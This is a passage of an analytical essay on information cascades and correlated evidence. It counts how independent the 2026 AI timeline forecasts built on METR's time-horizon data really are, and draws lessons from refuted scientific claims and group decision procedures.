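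Not everyone agreed, also. On September 15, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, so he could argue that companies could make such decisions separately.

### Grading the claims

In the table, "supported" means a claim has direct evidence, even if only testimony. "Unsupported" means the available evidence counts against the claim or fits another explanation better. "Untested" means nobody has collected the evidence needed to judge the claim.

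| Claim | Grade | Evidence that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Early texts strongly influenced which questions AI strategy studied | Supported | Early papers that reached the same questions without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom |
| Without those texts, the field would have studied different questions | Untested | The questions chosen by groups that began work before reading them |
| Some researchers chose topics by deferring to Yudkowsky | Supported, by their own accounts | Notes from the time that show other reasons |
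| The field as a whole accepted a sudden takeoff led by one project | Unsupported | Old surveys showing that public critics were a tiny minority |
| Those who accepted it would have done so whatever they thought of the arguments themselves | Untested | Records of their independent impressions before 2018 |
| Published arguments for a slow takeoff changed some people's minds | Supported, but nobody has counted them | Dated forecasts by the same people |
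| Measurements of AI doing AI research have changed opinions about takeoff | Untested | A repeated survey of the same researchers |
| The September 2026 endorsements were an information cascade | Unsupported | Private messages showing that leaders doubted the danger until others spoke |

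## Counting independent evidence behind AI timelines

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability are easier to trace than opinions about takeoff, because forecasters name a date and usually publish the data behind it. During 2026, the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic all wrote that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. To count the independent findings among these, a reader has to find out who measured what, and then decide how far to discount forecasts that share a source.

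### What ten forecasts are worth

Suppose each forecast's error has two parts, one that everybody shares because they used the same data and one that is the forecaster's own. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the correlation r between any two errors is the shared part's fraction of the average squared error. The average of n such forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

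forecasts whose errors have nothing in common.

Ten forecasts whose errors are correlated at 0.6 are worth about 1.6 independent forecasts. Averaging them reduces the 40% of squared error that is specific to each forecast to 4%, but leaves the shared 60% unchanged. The average therefore has 64% of a single forecast's squared error, and 1/0.64 is about 1.6. Adding a hundred more forecasts of the same kind would raise the total only to 1.7. Adding one equally accurate forecast from an unrelated source to the original ten would raise it to 2.6, provided the reader gives that forecast enough weight.

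Agreement also makes the error look smaller than it is. If each forecast typically misses by ten years, ten forecasts correlated at 0.6 typically differ from their average by only about six years. A reader who assumed they were independent would calculate that the average was accurate to within about two years, when its typical error is about eight.

Nobody can calculate r for AI timelines yet, because the forecasts' errors are unknown until the event happens. Any figure is a judgment about how much the forecasts have in common, and the reader has to trace their sources to make that judgment.

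### Biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Her estimate spread widely and became the best-known timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, guessed that the foundation held most of the money in AI safety. If so, its beliefs about timelines mattered to everyone who wanted a grant.

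Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. One of her anchors was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was the far larger amount it took for brains to evolve. According to Holden Karnofsky's summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, most of the result came from a third kind of anchor, the estimated computation needed to train an artificial neural network that computes about as much as a brain. Cotra combined the anchors and projected when somebody could afford the computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

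Suppose the compute requirement is estimated at about a thousand times what anyone can afford today, and the amount people can afford doubles every year. The predicted date is then ten years away. If the true requirement is 32 times smaller, the actual date is only five years away, and everyone who borrowed the estimate has predicted a date five years too late.

Cotra's median date was about 2050. Karnofsky, who then co-ran Open Philanthropy, relied on her report in a series of essays about why this century might be unusually important. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method as a way of setting rough limits. Someone who read both her report and his essays had still read only one estimate.

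The research group Epoch AI later built a model partly separate from Cotra's. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* explains that the two models are similar, but Epoch's estimates the required computation from trends in machine learning instead of from biology. With its default inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036. Replacing the biological estimate removes any error in it, but both models still assume that enough computation will produce transformative AI on a predictable schedule, so they share any error in that assumption.

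Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked both parts. *Bio Anchors*, an extract from Alexander's review, gives the two objections Alexander found most persuasive. The first was that the brain is the wrong guide altogether. The second was that AI advances through unpredictable paradigm shifts, while the report assumed gradual improvement. Yudkowsky argued that, by the report's figures, current algorithms were only about 50 times more efficient than those from before deep learning. If so, researchers could have matched any deep learning result of 2021 using the old methods and 50 times the computing power, which he thought absurd.

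A comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra's report had not treated training data as a separate requirement. A 2022 paper known as Chinchilla had since shown that the quantity of data matters as well as a model's size. The finding pointed towards later dates, whereas most other news since 2020 had pointed towards earlier ones.

In that update, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, that kinds of training that need less compute might be enough, and that the field had advanced surprisingly fast. She also said that very short timelines had become much more common around her in those two years. Her colleagues' opinions may have influenced her, but she gave reasons that readers could check.

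In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander credited Cotra's report with foreseeing the AI boom and judged that most of its disputed assumptions had held up, but he no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. If he is right, everyone who took their date from the report made the same mistake, however many of them there were.

### One chart and its readers

The most widely shared source today is METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, where Cotra now works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve

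chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

These numbers rest on few tasks. The suite has about 230, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The leading models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in that range. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw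 conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, relied heavily on METR's data. It gives forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Three of the four main reasons they listed were new METR data or a new reading of it. They also gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automation even sooner, which is social information, though they openly identified it as such.

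By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one that extrapolates company revenue and another that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of mid-2028 for the automated coder.

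He thought surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have made the date about six months earlier. He chose five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. His estimate of the current speed-up also drew on a METR study, the Anthropic surveys and a private estimate by Greenblatt. The new method used data other than METR's time horizons, but it was not independent of METR or of his colleagues.

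Kokotajlo was struck that the three forecasting methods "gave basically the same answer, independently". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs to confirm what they already believed, and that Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs. All three methods also feed into one larger model. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the three methods together provide only as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

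AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two doubling times that are easy to confuse. One is 4.7 months for hacking tasks, which AISI estimated in February 2026 from its own tests. AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of those tasks. The other is 4.2 months for software tasks, which AISI calculated from METR's data, according to a footnote. The first figure is separate from METR's evidence, though AISI measured difficulty in much the same way and tested some of the same models.

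Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, clearly separates outside evidence from the company's own. It lists the four-month doubling as outside evidence and credits METR in a footnote. The company's own evidence, presented later, is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, and that the median respondent in a March poll of 130 research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic warned that the true gain was probably lower.

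Some coverage missed these distinctions. gentic news' *Anthropic* attributed the four-month doubling to Anthropic's "internal metrics", which made METR's finding look like a second, independent one. This is a small case of what Greenberg called invention. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* made a harmless error by crediting METR with the 4.2-month figure that AISI had calculated.

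| Statement in 2026 | What it took from METR | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April: automated coder in 2028 or 2030 | Most of the reasons for the change | Revenue, progress compared with an earlier scenario, researchers' opinions |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August: slightly earlier dates | One of three methods and part of another | Revenue, Anthropic's staff surveys, colleagues' estimates |
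| AISI: hacking tasks, 4.7 months | Nothing | Its own tests |
| AISI: software tasks, 4.2 months | All the data | None |
| Anthropic: task length, four months | All the data | None |
| Anthropic: code written and staff output | Nothing | Its own records and surveys |

The claim that task length doubles every four or five months therefore rests on two sets of measurements, METR's and AISI's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two sets together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent sets.

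### How one mistake spreads

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon calculations. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

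A forecaster might have believed that the horizon had doubled every four months for two years, and expected some milestone once it was 128 times longer, which would take seven doublings, or 28 months. If the correction cut the latest measurement by 20% and left the first unchanged, the doubling time was actually 4.2 months and the milestone was 7.3 doublings away, or about 31 months. Everyone who used this method would have been about three months too early, and averaging their dates would not have reduced the error.

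The mistake had a different effect on anyone who used the 80% horizons, which had generally come out too low. A shared error can therefore make forecasts diverge as well as converge, so forecasters who disagree may still be relying on the same faulty source.

Three months is small compared with the errors that may remain. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters most and could make a horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The fitted curve can also give odd results. When a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve is steeper for a model that never fails easy tasks.

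The largest shared assumption is that success on tasks a computer can mark carries over to research, where success is harder to define. METR tested this in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The length of tasks AI could complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). But when AI models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

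Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* tells a reader more than another extrapolation of METR's chart would, because Naam used different data. He examined records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that AI handled much shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. He also found that, at 80% reliability, the length of the tasks AI handled at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. He had little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail.

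### Shared data without copying

None of this makes the forecasts a cascade, because analysts who study METR's data and reason for themselves have not set their own evidence aside. For example, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, cites METR's doubling times but also describes demonstrations of very large programming tasks and two rounds of new models that exceeded expectations. Kokotajlo deferred to colleagues on one number, but he also published the figure he would otherwise have leaned towards, so readers could still see his own estimate.

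The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Pooling what people privately know can correct a cascade, but if everyone has relied on the same flawed measurement, someone has to measure again.

METR's other report of November 2026 came closer to the conditions for a cascade, because outsiders had to take part of it on trust. METR staff had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version left out some of the findings that had most influenced the conclusions.

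Many of them changed their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They based the change on METR's estimate and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent. Mowshowitz read the same report but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were overreacting. He also thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

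### Dates two decades apart

The latest published forecasts differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its figures below come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and its figures come from its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as of July 2026.

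| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general AI", which passes a short list of language, maths and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "First general AI system", which must also pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
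| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

FRI defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which they think it is more likely than not to have arrived moves later, to the late 2050s.

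The definitions explain some of the gap but not most of it. AI Futures also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a harder standard than FRI's. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for reaching that standard was less than two and a half years away. The conditions differ too, since AI Futures assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, while FRI's panel had to allow for anything that might delay AI.

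FRI's panel knew of METR's work. Its experts expected the 80% horizon to grow from an hour and a half to eight hours by 2030. At one doubling every four months, that would take ten months, so most of them evidently expected the trend to slow sharply or distrusted it. Early results went against them. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

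A single cascade across the whole field would not leave people this far apart. Disagreement among FRI's experts is further evidence against one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty correctly, disagreement that large would mean their errors were almost uncorrelated. But they were probably overconfident, so the correlation could be much higher.

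The gap could instead arise because people copy others in their own group, and separate groups can settle on opposite answers. Metaculus offers the most obvious opportunity for copying, because its forecasters can usually see the crowd's current forecast. About 1,900 people had answered its question on the first general AI system, but if their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.3, they would count as about three independent forecasters.

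AI Futures fits the idea less well. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked closely together, yet their forecast dates still differed by two years in April. When a reader noted in August that the gap had not narrowed, one of the forecasters replied that this increasingly worried them and that the two should talk more. Another reader preferred that they keep their different views. By the formula, that reader was right, since two forecasters who talk until they agree may count as one. Their move to 2027 in November could reflect either the new evidence or such talks.

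The groups also overlap. METR and FRI ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). METR researcher Thomas Kwa simplified AI Futures' model and got a date of about 2032 for the near-complete automation of AI research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments or discussion, yet gives Anthropic's predicted date only about a 6% chance. These people had clearly heard one another's reasons but did not all adopt the same answer.

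So the disagreement is good evidence against a field-wide cascade, but it can't rule out copying within groups. To test for that, someone could ask each forecaster privately for a date before the group discusses a new result and again afterwards. If the dates moved closer together even though nobody had offered a new argument, the members were probably copying one another. Asking each forecaster what date they would give without METR's data would also show how much of their agreement comes from one chart.

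## Breaking a cascade and preventing the next one

Asking forecasters to give a date privately before they discuss a new result would test for copying and record evidence that a cascade might otherwise hide. Other methods can also reveal such evidence. In theory, a little of it should be enough to end a cascade, but refuted claims have often kept their supporters for years.

### What ends a cascade in theory

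In the basic model, a public result can end a cascade even if it is no stronger than one private signal. Someone with better evidence can also end it. Suppose private signals are right 60% of the time and two people have adopted an idea, which leads everyone after them to put the chance that it is good at 63%. A newcomer whose signal is right 65% of the time will reject the idea if her signal is unfavourable. If the others know how good her evidence is, their estimate falls to 48% and they start using their own signals. If her signal is favourable, their estimate rises to 76% and the cascade becomes harder to break.

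A cascade can also end as time passes. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith in which the right choice may change at any moment. As long as changes are fairly rare, cascades still form, but none lasts forever. The early choices become less and less reliable as a guide to the present, until someone acts on her own signal instead.

Overconfident dissenters, Bernardo and Welch's "entrepreneurs", can also break a cascade. *How fragile are information cascades?* works out how many of them a group needs if nobody can tell who copied. If they stay common, they keep making mistakes, but if they become rare too quickly, a wrong cascade can last forever. The best compromise in the long run is for the t-th person to follow her own signal with probability c/t, where c depends on the quality of the signals.

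For signals that are right 60% of the time, c is about 99. The first 99 people would ignore one another, the 200th would ignore the others about half the time, and the 1,000th one time in ten. The 1,000th person would then be wrong about 4% of the time, compared with 31% if everybody copied whenever that improved their own chances of being right. For signals that are right 75% of the time, c is only about 15. So the weaker a field's evidence, the longer its members should work separately before they start following one another. The formula is for very long sequences, so the numbers don't apply literally to a field of fifty people.

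### Why fragile mistakes last

How long a fragile cascade lasts depends on how often something happens that could break it. Suppose a field has wrongly adopted an idea, and a contrary result as strong as one private signal appears every twenty years on average. In the earlier example, such a result reversed a wrong cascade 47% of the time and otherwise left it in place. The mistake would then last about 43 years on average.

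American appeal courts may be in this position, because the Supreme Court seldom corrects them while they agree. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, modelled courts that each have some private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret a law. In their real example, six appeal courts upheld a law before the Supreme Court found one of the law's basic provisions unconstitutional.

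*When Common Law Ages* (2024), a study of citations in two centuries of American judicial opinions, found that courts have become more inclined to follow established paths. A few powerful courts still change direction through landmark rulings, such as the 1954 decision against school segregation. Judges have a duty to respect precedent, though, so the trend doesn't measure how often they are in a cascade.

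In medicine, the closest equivalent to a Supreme Court ruling is a large randomised trial, but agreement among doctors can also make such a trial harder to run. By the 1990s, most doctors believed that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease after the menopause. When the US National Institutes of Health funded a trial, critics called it a waste of money, or even unethical, because half the women would miss out on the "known benefits". According to *Getting It Right*, a report on clinical trials, the institutes halted the trial in July 2002 because the treatment seemed to increase the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke.

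The doctors' belief was probably not a cascade. It came mainly from observational studies, in which the women who took hormones were also leaner, better educated and less likely to smoke. Everyone who relied on those studies was exposed to the same bias, so pooling what doctors privately knew would not have revealed the error. The trial revealed it, but only because a funder was willing to test something that most people thought they knew.

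### A gene for depression

Research on the genetics of depression shows, over a longer period, what contrary results can and can't do. In 1996, a study of 1,024 people reported that depressed people often had an unusual version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA in a gene that helps transport the brain chemical serotonin. About 450 studies followed over the next two decades, most of them positive. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) describes how researchers linked it to insomnia, post-traumatic stress and a tendency to nostalgia, and worked out how it affected the brain. According to Washington University School of Medicine's *Study reverses thinking on genetic links to stress, depression*, a 2003 paper on how the gene interacts with stress received more than 4,000 citations.

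Contrary evidence appeared early. A team reported the first failed replication in 2005, and in 2009 Risch and colleagues combined the available studies and found no effect. But another team combined 54 studies and found what it called strong evidence that the gene made people more vulnerable to stress. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression. Combined analyses existed for 26 of them, and seven of those were statistically significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

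Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues then tested the 18 genes most studied for depression in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They registered their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes were. Slate Star Codex reports their estimate that detecting even the strongest plausible effect of a single gene would take about 34,000 people, while the median earlier study had 345.

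The teams had collected their own data, so this wasn't a simple cascade. If a gene has no effect and researchers report every test, about one test in twenty will look positive by chance. That would be about 23 of the 450 studies, but most of them were positive. Teams must have been choosing which analyses to report, or journals which studies to publish. The popular claim seems to have influenced which evidence was published, so hundreds of papers looked like independent support when they weren't.

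It also explains why the failed replications had so little effect. In the basic model, a contrary result counts for as much, or nearly as much, as all the public evidence for an idea, but in 2005 it was one small study against dozens. Slate Star Codex suspected that the warnings had merely persuaded people that the subject was controversial and that both sides had plenty of evidence.

Keller told his university, CU Boulder, in *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019) that geneticists had known for years that this approach was flawed, while researchers in psychology and other fields kept publishing small studies. *Major Depressive Disorder*, a review of theories of depression, reports that an expert panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health had recommended abandoning such studies. Work already published in a neighbouring field could have ended the error.

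Responses to Border and colleagues have been mixed. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* cites their result as a reason to move away from studies of hand-picked genes. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* concedes that the early work failed but defends a narrower use of the method, in research on how patients respond to drugs. Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022) were still reviewing the old literature three years after Border and colleagues' large null result, in *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*. Their search ended in March 2019, the month that result appeared online. A study in Pakistan, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, found no link with any of the genes but recommended studying them in more detail.

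Money may also have slowed the change. Companies sell genetic tests that are supposed to help psychiatrists choose which antidepressant to prescribe. One popular test includes the serotonin gene, and its maker had recently sold for $410 million. Such a company has reason to defend claims about the gene, even if its scientists privately doubt them.

### What refutation does to citations

Other refuted claims have had similar histories. *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined papers that cited two famous 1993 studies suggesting that vitamin E protects the heart. A large trial contradicted this in 2000, but half of the papers that cited the 1993 studies in 2005 were still favourable to them. The results were similar for claims that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease.

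Papers that also cited the contradicting trial were much less favourable to the claim. Perhaps reading the trial changed people's minds, or perhaps only people who already doubted the claim mentioned it. Many supporters ignored the trial. *The saga of the many studies wrongly associating mitochondrial DNA* describes the same neglect in research on a genetic variant and breast cancer. Between 2009 and early 2014, two studies that reported a link received 195 citations, while two that found none received 45. One review cited a negative study to support the statement that the variant causes cancer.

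Psychology has better evidence on failed replications, because one large project repeated many studies at about the same time. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 of them. A failed replication reduced later citations of the original by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could easily have been chance. A citation needn't be an endorsement, but fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited the attempt to repeat it. Direct criticism may not help much either. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that favourable citations keep counteracting efforts to correct entrenched myths, such as the idea that pupils have distinct learning styles.

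A field sometimes changes after its leader dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

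Nobody learned anything new about the science from the leader's death, so these fields don't behave like the basic model. Outsiders may have stayed away earlier because they expected hostile reviewers, or because they assumed the leader had already found everything worthwhile. Only the second reason resembles a cascade. The results also don't show that the dead scientists were wrong, since a field can benefit from new questions even when its old answers were right.

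### Writing judgements down first

A cascade is easier to prevent than to break. The simplest way is for everyone to write down a judgement before anyone speaks. If eleven people each have a signal that is right 60% of the time, the majority of their written judgements is right 75% of the time, compared with 63% for a cascade.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Khanna and Slezak in which a firm chooses whether employees announce recommendations in front of their team or report them separately to a manager. Employees who announce them to the team tend to copy one another, and they put less effort into collecting evidence because they expect to learn from their colleagues. Separate reports avoid both problems, so the firm does better with them as long as it can cheaply keep employees from conferring. A grant panel could do the same by collecting scores before its meeting, but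 only if members submit them before seeing anyone else's.

Discussion can still help when it happens in small, separate groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate facts such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers. The groups couldn't hear each other, so an error in one didn't spread to the rest. Facts of this kind are easier to reason about than most research questions, but the procedure is simple enough for any workshop to try.

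Written judgements would not have corrected the doctors' belief about hormone therapy, though, because they had all relied on the same biased studies.

### Letting juniors speak first

Groups that prefer to talk from the start can at least ask junior members to speak before senior ones, as the Sanhedrin did. US Navy courts still use a similar order. This order stops a senior person from starting a cascade, but juniors can still start one among themselves.

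Suppose ten juniors have signals that are right 60% of the time and one senior colleague has a signal that is right 80% of the time. If she speaks first, everybody copies her and the group is right 80% of the time. If the juniors speak first, the rest copy the leading option once it is ahead by two. If the group then decides by majority vote, the juniors nearly always outvote her, and the group is right only about 70% of the time. If she makes the decision herself after listening to them, accuracy returns to 80%, because ten juniors in a cascade reveal only two signals' worth of evidence, which isn't enough to change her mind.

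Written judgements do better than either speaking order. If everyone writes first and the group gives the senior person's view about three and a half times the weight of a junior's, the group is right 83% of the time. The improvement is small because the senior person knows so much more than the juniors. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Ottaviani and Sørensen that speaking in reverse order of expertise isn't always best, and this example shows how it can fail.

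### Reporting two numbers

Researchers usually can't hide their opinions from each other until a vote, but they can report their independent impressions separately from the estimates they reach after deferring to colleagues. Suppose the accepted view in a field is that an idea has an 80% chance of being right. Ten people study it independently, and each arrives at 30%. Out of respect for their colleagues, each moves halfway toward the accepted view and reports 55%. A reader who sees ten estimates of 55% will conclude that the idea is more likely right than wrong. If each person reported both 30% and 55%, the reader would know that everyone who had looked closely was doubtful.

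*Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that people say where they got a piece of information, so that listeners who hear it twice don't count it as two pieces. It also recommends that people say when they are deferring to an expert. They can tell a challenger to argue with the expert instead, and can say what would make them stop trusting that expert, such as a visible error in an important argument.

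These are one writer's suggestions, and they depend on researchers admitting when they are deferring to others, which people often hide, sometimes from themselves. It helps if colleagues treat "I'm deferring on this" as a respectable answer. A young researcher who expects to lose standing by saying it will invent a reason for her view, and her listeners will mistake that reason for independent evidence.

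### Publishing reasons to people who will read them

Publishing the reasons behind a view lets others check them, but only if they read more than one side. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* examined reviews of whether low-fat diets help people who already have heart disease. The reviews seemed to disagree more because they relied on different trials than because they interpreted the same trials differently. An earlier study of research on dietary salt found two nearly separate literatures, one for each side. Both sides had published their reasons, but someone following either side's citations could still miss the other's evidence.

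The same problem undermined the failed replications in psychology. Von Hippel suggested that journals require authors to cite attempts to repeat a study alongside the study itself, and that search engines display those attempts more prominently. Readers would then come across the contrary result even if they didn't suspect it existed. Authors could end up citing replications they haven't read, but the citations would still help other readers find them.

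### Paying for tests and for dissent

A person who follows her own signal against a cascade usually does worse herself, but everyone after her benefits. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, compare this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. They see sticking to one's own evidence as a form of cooperation. They doubt that groups often owe their success to members who reason badly, and suggest looking instead for the same kinds of reasons that lead people to cooperate elsewhere.

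One possible reason is that the same people judge ideas together repeatedly. Suppose ten researchers judge a long series of ideas, rotating the order in which they go, and agree that whoever is third will always follow her own signal. When the first two have adopted an idea, the third loses about three percentage points of accuracy, like Researcher 3 in the basic model, and each of the seven people after her gains between three and five. Over many ideas, all ten are better off than if they had copied, although each would do better still by breaking the agreement when she is third.

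Large fields can't rely on such agreements, so a funder might pay people to check accepted claims. But paying for criticism can make dissent less informative. Suppose that at first only people with unfavourable signals dissent, and a dissent is 1.5 times as likely if the idea is bad as if it is good. If a prize for criticism then leads half the people with favourable signals to dissent too, the ratio falls to 1.14, and colleagues are right to take less notice. The funder can avoid this by paying for a good test, whatever the result. Paying people for being right also avoids it, but if a question won't have an answer for thirty years, there is nothing to base the payment on.

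Two funders in effective altruism offered prizes for dissent about AI. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX collapsed two months later, before the fund could judge the main competition. Open Philanthropy then held a smaller contest and in 2023 divided $225,000 among six essays. One winner argued that investors in financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon, and another that AI systems were, by default, very unlikely to deceive their makers.

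Open Philanthropy said that its judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. That was a sensible way to encourage criticism, and it put objections in front of people who controlled a lot of money. But the announcement didn't report the judges' estimates from before and after they read the entries, so outsiders can't tell whether the essays changed anyone's mind. A funder could measure this by having its judges record their probabilities before reading and again afterward, and publishing both sets.

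### When everyone asks the same assistant

These measures all assume that people start with separate evidence. That may be less true if researchers consult the same AI assistant before forming an opinion. The assistant is then like a fashion leader, except that each user may think she has made up her own mind.

Suppose eleven researchers judge an idea separately, and each has an even chance of adopting a shared assistant's answer instead of relying on her own signal. If the assistant and the signals are all right 60% of the time, using the assistant doesn't change any researcher's accuracy. But it lowers the accuracy of a majority vote from 75% to 62%, slightly worse than a cascade. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises to 81%. A shared assistant does harm when it is no more accurate than its users and they don't notice how often they agree because they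 adopted its answer.

Using different AI assistants may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tests, but their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily independent.

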